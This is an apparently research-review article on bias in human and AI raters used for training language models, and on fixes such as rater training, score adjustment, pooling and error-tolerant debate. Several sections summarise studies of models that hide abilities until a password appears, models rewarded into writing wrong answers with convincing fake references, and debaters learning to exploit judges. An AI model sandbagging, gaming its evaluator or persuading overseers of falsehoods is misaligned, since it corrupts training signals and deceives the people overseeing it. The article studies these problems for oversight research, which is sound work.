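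*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) comes closest to a trial of training for preference raters. Participants compared short routes through a simple grid game. The researchers taught some of them to prefer the route that collected more points, and others to prefer the route whose moves were closer to the best ones available. A control group learned the game but neither rule. The training was meant to make people's choices fit the formula that a developer uses to learn from them. It resembles frame-of-reference training because it gives raters a shared standard, but it does not teach them to ignore a misleading cue. The game also has none of the persuasive language that makes a chatbot's answers hard to judge.

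No one appears to have published a controlled trial of bias training for people who compare language models' answers. The nearest evidence comes from students, crowd workers and physicians doing other tasks, most of whom were tested within two days of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference data usually comes from paid annotators working in managed production systems rather than under laboratory conditions. A correction that works on five texts in a single sitting might not last through a month of annotation.

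Such a trial would need sound and flawed answers in both confident and cautious tones. Researchers could produce them with hidden instructions like those Hosking and colleagues used, and have experts check the answers.

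## How correcting a bias differs from teaching a skill

Developers often can't tell from a rater's mistakes alone whether bias or a lack of skill caused them. How raters respond to training gives further clues, and researchers have found similar clues in language models.

### Nine sessions of mammograms

In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained fifteen adults with no medical background to recognise abnormal mammograms (breast X-rays). In each of nine sessions, participants judged 720 images and learned after each one whether it was normal. Nobody told them what to look for. They took the same 200-image test before the training, right after it, and seven to ten days later, seeing each image for half a second.

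| | Before | Right after | 7–10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.28 |

The gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant and had disappeared by the last test, while the change in criterion was significant and mostly lasted. Participants had almost no bias at first, and the training biased them towards calling images abnormal. Raat and colleagues suggest that people took missed cancers more seriously than false alarms. It may also have mattered that 60% of the training images were abnormal. Someone who always answered "abnormal" would have been right slightly more often than an unbiased person with a d′ of 0.38.

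Nine of the fifteen people improved during the training, and their d′ on the test rose by 0.21, but they too had lost most of the gain by the last test.

Judging an image at a glance is unusually hard, but skill also comes slowly in more ordinary tasks. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020), novices did 180 practice trials a day for four days. They started at chance and improved even on new X-rays, but still made many mistakes. *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, guidance from a European working group, recommends that doctors read 50–150 scans under supervision before reporting alone. It puts expert level at more than 1,000 scans and advises reading over 150 a year to stay proficient.

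Some people can learn a narrow skill in under an hour. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) showed students X-rays of hips and told them after each one whether they had been right. The five best students needed an estimated 1,100 images, or 52 minutes, to match qualified radiologists on new images. The average student had not matched even trainee radiologists after 1,280 images. A course that works in an hour may therefore have taught a skill rather than corrected a bias.

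### Clues from how people respond to training

The table sets out what we would expect from each kind of training.

| | Correcting a bias | Teaching a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Often an hour or less | Usually hundreds of examples |
| Instruction without practice | Sometimes enough | Rarely enough |
| Feedback | Helps people apply what they were told | Shows people what to look for |
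| Further training | Soon adds little | Keeps adding for a long time |
| Transfer | Other subjects in which the same cue misleads | New cases of the same kind |
| Measurements | c moves towards zero for each version of the cue | d′ rises among items that share the cue |

The debiasing games fit the fourth row, since people who played only the first level improved about as much as those who played all three. The beginner in *Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS* took far longer to reach a plateau when learning to grade ultrasound scans of neck arteries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the beginner's agreement with an expert rose from 0.29 after 50 patients to 0.50 after 200, and then levelled off.

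Telling raters to correct a bias is more informative when it works than when it fails. If raters catch more legal errors after being told to ignore tone, and don't reject more sound answers, they must already have known the law, because the instruction didn't teach them any. If they don't improve, they may lack the knowledge, or they may have it and forget to apply the instruction. For example, crowd workers showed a halo effect even though they were instructed to judge each kind of error separately.

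Feedback is a weaker clue because it seems to help with both kinds of training. It isn't always essential for learning a skill, since the students learning to find hip fractures kept improving during a final test without feedback. Transfer would be a good clue, because a rater who stops trusting a confident tone should do better in every subject they know, whereas learning to find hip fractures shouldn't help with lung tumours. But few studies of debiasing have tested transfer to realistic tasks.

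The measurements in the last row are the most direct evidence, but only if researchers calculate them separately for each version of the cue, as in the example of confident and hedged answers.

Before training raters, a developer can also check whether they already have the skill by giving them pairs of answers written in the same tone. Raters who can pick the better answer from these pairs, but not from pairs with different tones, have the skill and are not using it. Researchers test language models in a similar way, by comparing a model's performance under ordinary conditions with its performance under conditions that bring out its best work.

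### Unlocking an ability a model already has

A developer can often improve a model's answers by changing the prompt (the text the model responds to) or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples). Either method may bring out an ability the model already had. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied elicitation in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

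For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on examples from one group of problems also led to good performance on others. But when the examples were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used.

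In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a new method to hide abilities, and these were harder to unlock. A suitable prompt still recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models by adjusting the models' internal activity. Accuracy stayed low until the adjustment passed a threshold, whereas someone learning to read scans improves gradually. An adjustment derived from school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects.

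These models are an artificial test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that when a hidden ability is very easy to unlock, success is better evidence that the ability was poorly hidden than that the method is strong.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model whose abilities nobody had hidden. Before any reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 78% when the researchers made every answer begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%, and that training had made the same opening much more common.

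Starting an answer with "Okay" works, though the word contains no advice about mathematics, because it began most of the worked reasoning in part of the model's training data. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting answers with "Chicken" had a similar effect.

### Teaching a model something new

Before training, a model with a hidden ability can look the same as one without it, because both fail the test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why examples affect the two cases differently. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example is enough to show which kind of reply the developer wants, because the model can already produce all three.

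If a task instead requires 20 unfamiliar concepts, the training examples must cover all of them. This takes about 72 randomly drawn examples on average, since many will repeat concepts already covered. In this simplified account, the benefit of each new example grows until nearly all the concepts are covered and then shrinks.

Experiments support the difference in scale. *Bits That Count* measured how much useful information models absorbed from training on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, and found that eliciting an ability a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to the same level. Language models typically have billions of parameters, the numbers that training changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting just 10–100 of them could achieve up to half the gain from full fine-tuning.

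Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning teaches models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) explains that models without this training catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggests that the training mostly raises the odds of solutions the model could already produce. In one case described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), first-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model became more reliable without solving a wider range of problems. But other experiments found gains that are hard to explain as better odds of producing existing solutions.

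*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that what a model needs to learn depends on what it can already do. A model that sometimes solves the whole problem only needs to do so more often. A model that can do every step separately must learn to combine them, and one that can't do some of the steps has to learn those first. Qu has studied this scheme only on artificial tasks with three small models.

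### AI judges that know about their biases

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges have biases too. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of reducing seven such biases without any training. In one, they named the bias in the prompt and warned the judge against it. In the other, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for that bias and then reconsidered.

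The researchers tested three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) on 500 items for each bias. In the items on citations, confident wording and formatting, they made the wrong answer look better and the correct one look worse. The table shows the judges' average percentage of correct verdicts, except for answer order, where it shows how often, on average, they gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places.

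| What the judge might favour | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 88 | 88 | 95 |
| The answer in a particular position | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| The answer most people supposedly prefer | 91 | 94 | 95 |
| A positive tone | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| Invented citations | 67 | 83 | 77 |
| Confident wording | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Professional formatting | 95 | 94 | 97 |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The warning improved 13 and slightly worsened 7, including formatting for all three judges. The warning helped most with invented citations. The ordinary prompt already told judges to avoid bias, so the benefit came from naming a specific bias.

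The experiment does not show whether the warning made verdicts on unbiased items worse. On the citation items, the warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes and, based on the final score, turned only about three correct verdicts into wrong ones. But the wrong answer always had the citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Ignoring references altogether, as the warning instructed, could do harm when a real reference supports a correct answer.

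Yang, Bao and colleagues instead trained a separate model to detect four biases in a judge's verdicts: length, answer order, majority opinion and positive tone (*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, NeurIPS 2025). They trained it on about 1,670 written analyses of verdicts. When the detector finds bias, it generates an explanation of the problem, and the judge evaluates the item again. Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points on the three biases other than order. It raised consistency, the share of items judged correctly both with and without the misleading feature, by 10.9 points across all four.

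Telling the judge LLaMA-3.1-70B to avoid favouring long answers raised its accuracy on the length items only from 56% to 58%, compared with 94% when it used the detector.

Some of the detector's benefit probably came from its own skill at the task. The length items were mathematics problems in two versions. In the first, both answers showed their working, while in the second, the correct answer was just a number and the wrong one was long. With the detector, the weakest judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was right on 92% of the second version but on both versions of only 44% of the problems. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the first version, about the same as guessing. Removing a preference for length from a judge that is guessing would not make it 92% accurate, so the detector must have either solved the problems or steered the judge towards short answers.

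Yang and colleagues partly addressed the second possibility with check sets in which the longer answer, or the one the majority preferred, was always right. A detector trained only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased failed completely when the longer answer was right, but one trained on written analyses still performed well. These checks tested the detector's labels rather than the judge's final verdicts. The main results also do not show how often the detector turned correct verdicts into wrong ones on ordinary items.

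Yin and colleagues tried the detector with their three newer judges. All three became less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though the detector had been trained on this position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60%. On the three biases outside its training, the detector lowered accuracy in five of nine cases.

A developer can repeat a warning or a self-critique with every answer an AI judge reads, whereas human raters have to remember what they learned. These results therefore suggest which corrections a capable judge can use, but not how long the effects of a course would last in people.

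### A more skilled model under a biased evaluator

The three main components of reinforcement learning are the starting model, the reward function and the prompts, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). Correcting an evaluator's bias changes the reward function, and so which answers earn a high score, while teaching the model a skill changes which answers it can write. Progress on one does not make up for failure on the other, and a biased evaluator can do more harm when the model is more skilled.

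Suppose an evaluator gives extra points for scholarly references without checking that they exist. The table shows four possible answers to a question, with invented scores out of ten.

| Answer | True quality | Biased score | Which model can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but brief | 6 | 6 | Both |
| Correct and complete | 8 | 8 | Skilled model only |
| Wrong, with clumsy fake references | 2 | 4 | Both |
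| Wrong, with convincing fake references | 2 | 9 | Skilled model only |

Training pushes each model towards the highest-scoring answer it can write. The less skilled model learns to write the brief, correct answer, which has a true quality of 6. The skilled model learns to write the convincing fake, which has a true quality of 2. If the evaluator learns to check references and scores every answer at its true quality, the skilled model learns to write the complete answer instead, which has a true quality of 8.

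The weaker model gives the brief answer with or without the correction. A developer who tested the evaluators' course only with that model would conclude that the course was useless.

Extra skill does harm only when the evaluator's bias is larger than the true difference in quality between the best honest answer and the convincing fake. If convincing references earned only three extra points instead of seven, the skilled model would write the complete answer even under the biased evaluator. In a related experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval made wrong answers more persuasive while barely improving correctness. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the underlying worry that a model may represent the truth internally but write whatever its evaluator will approve of.

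Correcting the evaluator does not teach the model anything it can't already produce by chance. Suppose a model produces the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the developer samples 64 attempts per question. Even a perfect evaluator will have a right answer to reward on only about 0.6% of questions. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a method that rewards only final answers may need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on the starting model.

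### Is noticing a bias a skill?

One objection to this contrast is that people may need skill to notice a bias. Results from the debiasing games support this objection. Players gave fewer biased answers than people who watched the video, although the viewers were better at naming the biases.

Yin and colleagues argue that bias in AI judges is a preference rather than a lack of knowledge, because the judge already knows how to evaluate fairly. But one of their examples suggests that this knowledge is not enough. A judge chose an answer that cited Andrew Wakefield's paper linking vaccination to autism. When it reviewed its choice, the judge recognised that the paper was fraudulent but still concluded that it had not been biased, because the answer addressed the question.

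Qu's middle category may describe many human raters too. They know that a confident tone proves nothing and how to check a claim, but they don't combine the two while judging. Such raters would need practice on real answers rather than another warning or a textbook. Frame-of-reference training can also correct a bias and teach a skill at the same time, since it can correct raters' leniency while teaching them a standard they did not know.

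The boundary is just as vague for models. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not supply the ability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Many prompts, such as a few worked examples, fall in between.

Noticing a bias is a skill, but a different one from knowing the subject. A course might make raters better at noticing when tone influences them without teaching them any law. They would then judge legal answers more accurately when the answers differ in tone, but not when the tone is the same, so a developer can measure the two skills separately.

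If raters have learned to notice bias in general, they should also resist cues that their course never mentioned. A course could check this by teaching them about tone and testing them on formatting. Yin and colleagues tried something similar by asking Claude to look for any systematic bias, without naming one. For answer order and positive tone, this worked as well as naming the bias. For invented citations, it raised accuracy only from 79% to 81%, while naming the bias raised it to 84%. For length, it achieved less than a fifth of the improvement that came from naming the bias.

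## Dealing with the errors that training leaves

Most of the courses described so far reduced errors without eliminating them. The national risk analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions after their lesson. A small remaining error may matter little when an evaluator judges ordinary answers, but it can do far more damage when a developer uses the ratings to select answers or train a model, because both processes favour answers that get undeservedly high ratings.

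### How selection magnifies a small error

Suppose a model writes 100 candidate answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one that the evaluator rates highest. Each candidate has a 5% chance of being a bad answer that fools the evaluator. If every fooling answer gets a higher rating than every other answer, the developer avoids keeping one only when there are none among the 100 candidates. For a share p of fooling answers and n candidates:

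P(top-rated answer fools the evaluator) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.05 and n at 100, this comes to about 99%. The table shows the result for other values.

| Candidates | 5% fool the evaluator | 1% fool the evaluator | 0.1% fool the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A course that cuts the share of answers evaluators misjudge from 5% to 1% removes four-fifths of the errors on single answers. But with 100 candidates to choose from, it prevents only about a third of the bad selections. To bring the chance of a bad selection below 5%, the course would have to reduce the share to about one answer in 2,000.

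The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, but answers from one model to one question often share faults. In the extreme case, all the candidates would fool the evaluator on 5% of questions and none would on the rest, so the chance of a bad selection would stay at 5% however many answers the model wrote.

It also assumes that fooling answers always score highest. Suppose instead that ratings follow a bell curve and that fooling the evaluator adds only one standard deviation to an answer's rating. The highest-rated of 100 candidates is then a fooling answer about 32% of the time when 5% of answers fool the evaluator, and about 8% of the time when 1% do. Training is much more useful in this case, and a course that reduced the undeserved bonus would also help.

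Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more common, so its effect is similar to keeping the best of 100 answers. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when raters approved more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on approval. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same problem in models trained on an AI judge's verdicts.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. It focuses on tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. If developers train the agents to win reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In most fields, later work exposes such errors, but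 in safety research a developer might release a dangerous model before that happens.

They list selecting and training judges, better reviewing tools and structured discussion among the ways to improve human judgement. They think these measures are unlikely to be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They argue for this without testing it experimentally, and they do not estimate how quickly optimisation would concentrate the errors.

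### Adjusting scores for harsh and lenient raters

Developers can correct some errors after the raters have finished. The many-facet Rasch model, which testing organisations use to score essays, estimates from one set of ratings both how good each output is and how harsh each rater is. An output that happened to get harsh raters then moves up, and one that got lenient raters moves down. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write the model as:

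log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j gives output n a score of k rather than k − 1 on quality i, such as accuracy. On the right:

- θ_n is how good the output is.
- δ_i is how hard it is to score well on that quality.
- ρ_j is how severe the rater is.
- τ_jk is how reluctant the rater is to go from k − 1 to k, which captures habits such as keeping to the middle of the scale.

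Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give an answer a 5 or a 6. A rater one unit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, will give the 6 only 27% of the time.

A statistical model can separate harsh raters from bad outputs only if the raters' work overlaps. If one group rates only model A and another rates only model B, low scores for model B could come from poor outputs or harsh raters.

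Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the method on 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had published. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. By average score, the best language model had been trained without human feedback and ranked between the human writers and the three-sentence rule. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above the human writers and all the other language models. Some of the raters who had scored the top model were unusually harsh.

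The change in ranking is surprisingly large, given that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, which should have spread harsh and lenient raters fairly evenly across the sources. The researchers could not estimate a joint model for all the sources, so they fit the model to each source separately, which may not put the sources on exactly the same scale. They had no independent measure of quality to check whether the new ranking was more accurate, and they call the work a proof of concept.

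The method cannot detect an error that all raters share. If every rater is one unit too harsh, the ratings are the same as they would be if every output were one unit worse. If every rater gives confident answers an extra unit, the model counts that unit as higher quality.

The standard model also assumes that a rater is equally harsh on every output. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may be harsher on some cases than on others, and that their severity may change as they work. An analyst who records each answer's tone can add a term for tone to the model and test whether some raters favour confident answers more than other raters do. The model would still treat a preference that all raters share equally as a difference in quality between the answers.

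High agreement between raters does not remove the errors that training leaves. In Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), *Rating the Raters*, nine language models scored online comments for signs of hate speech and agreed closely about which comments called for violence. But they used the response scale inconsistently. Moving up to a stronger response sometimes took less evidence than the previous step up the scale.

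The adjustment is most useful for ratings such as scores out of ten, since a rater's general harshness has little effect on comparisons between two answers. Unlike rater error training, it corrects for leniency without telling raters what a good set of scores should look like. That training reduced halo in managers' ratings but did not reliably make them more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also suggest using the estimates to identify the most extreme raters and give them further training.

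### Confidence, pooling, discussion and time

In its agenda, UK AISI proposes research into four ways of getting better judgements from raters:

- giving more weight to verdicts that raters are confident about, or to raters whose confidence better matches their accuracy
- pooling the verdicts of several raters
- letting raters discuss an output before they rate it
- giving raters more time

Weighting raters' votes by confidence helps only if confident raters are more often right. If three raters call an answer flawed with 60% confidence and two call it sound with 95% confidence, adding up the confidence gives 180 points for "flawed" and 190 for "sound", so the minority wins. The weighting has corrected a mistake if those two raters know the subject, but has overturned the right verdict if a polished answer has fooled them.

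Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested weighting, pooling and discussion among people who judged debates between AI models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about unfamiliar technology, for example on whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

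Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time after reading the debate, so most of the gain came from the debate itself, and pooling added between one and four percentage points. Judging by the percentages, there were 72 groups, so after the debate weighted votes got two more decisions right than ordinary ones.

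The judges' confidence did help indicate which verdicts were right. Verdicts held with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of verdicts met that standard. But nobody had trained these debaters to exploit the judges, and debaters that learned to make people confident in false statements would make confidence a worse guide. Confidence can mislead even without such training. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, the people who made the most mistakes about AI-generated faces tended to be the most confident.

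Discussion did not improve judges' accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. After reading the debate, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% after. UK AISI cites earlier research in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy. Carro and colleagues' judges had just read arguments for both sides, so they may have had little to add.

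In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes having a jury judge debates between AI models, but warns that pooling verdicts can make errors worse when the jurors share a bias.

Carro and colleagues' tests with AI judges support this warning. The researchers used prompts to give some judges in each panel a false belief and the others a true one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time during discussion and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also played different characters, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

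Giving raters extra time has had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues' participants gained something from 20 minutes of research, but they also became more confident in the AI model's wrong answers. More time per answer also means fewer rated answers for the same money. UK AISI suggests that raters should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases and save their time for those in between, and asks whether people can learn to do this. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and limited expertise as separate obstacles to supervision. Extra time should help more with limited attention than with limited expertise.

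### Debate that tolerates wrong answers

Irving and Askell's superjudge proposal is to find or train better judges for debates. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving assumes that judges will still make some errors in unknown places, and changes the rules so that these errors cannot let a false claim win.

One AI model, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. They break the claim into smaller questions until they reach ones that a person can answer directly. Irving assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. Bob may then choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any others.

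If Alice's claim is false and seems true only because humans answered some questions wrongly, Bob can choose exactly those questions and correct the answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if her argument still holds after any set of replacements Bob could choose. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters' abilities are limited. A drawback of the rule is that Alice can lose with a true claim that depends on only a few answers.

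*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how much arguments can differ in the number of errors they withstand. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 50 of them do, one wrong judgement about a paper could reverse the conclusion. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of those judgements would have to be wrong to reverse it.

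In Li and colleagues' version of debate, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he can't, he picks one of the supporting papers at random for a person to check. If Alice has falsely claimed that 66 papers support the conclusion, each check has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a paper that does not. But the proof takes human judgement as given, so the protocol offers no protection when the person checking the paper wrongly approves it.

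Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that it is natural to require a conclusion to hold even if a few of the answers behind it are wrong, because people make mistakes and a conclusion without this robustness is not very meaningful. They suggest increasing robustness by rewording a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would remove many accidental mistakes, but not a mistake that most people make however the question is worded.

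### Which questions to count

The weak point of Irving's proposal is the choice of questions used to measure ε. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. If trained debaters draw half of the questions that decide debates from the other 1%, people will answer about half of those deciding questions incorrectly.

Developers could instead measure ε over the questions that trained debaters raise, which they can find by reading the debates. But they would still have to assume that people answer most of these questions correctly, which is harder to believe when the debaters have learned to seek out ones that people get wrong.

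*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a protocol where a person checks one model's claims. The protocol's guarantees depend on limits to how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Because the model's answers can influence which questions come next, the limit on passing false claims must hold at every point in every possible conversation, not just on average.

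Wei Dai, in a comment on the proposal, raised the possibility that counting all ordinary questions could also make Irving's rule too strict. The answers that matter to any one claim may be such a small fraction of the total that Bob can replace all of them, and Alice would then lose even with a true claim.

Bob's set of questions would also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, for each question, whether to replace the human answer. Developers could test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it does not replace too many answers. However, the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

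Developers must also choose a value for ε, the assumed error rate. Wei Dai objected that this is hard to measure without known answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judges with better-resourced teams, or raising ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lowering it a little. The second option would give the highest error rate that developers can tolerate, but people's actual error rate could be higher, and Irving admitted that the option was not ideal.

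Early evidence on training models through debate without Irving's rule is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that used AI feedback. In one, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained with a standard method.

### Comparison with training

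The table compares these remedies with training.

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | What developers need to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Biases that the course covers | Which biases raters have, and the correct answers to practice questions |
| Rasch adjustment | Differences in severity and use of the scale | Who rated what, with enough overlap between raters |
| Confidence weighting | Errors that raters are unsure about | That confidence goes with accuracy on these outputs |
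| Pooling | Errors that differ between raters | That raters' errors are fairly independent |
| Discussion | Errors that another rater can explain | That people do not simply follow the majority |
| More time | Oversights | Which outputs are worth checking for longer |
| Error-tolerant debate | Errors in unknown places, including shared ones | How common the errors are at most, and among which questions |

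Pooling and Rasch adjustment do not remove a bias that all raters share. Training can reduce such a bias only if developers have identified it. Error-tolerant debate does not require them to know what the bias is, but they do need an upper limit on how often it causes wrong answers.

Training could make error-tolerant debate more practical. If a course reduced judges' errors from 5% of the relevant questions to 1%, developers could let Bob replace fewer answers, and Alice could win with more true claims. But the same course could make pooling raters' verdicts less useful, because raters who have learned the same rules from the same examples may make more similar mistakes. A developer who wants to pool verdicts should measure how often raters are wrong together as well as how often each is wrong.
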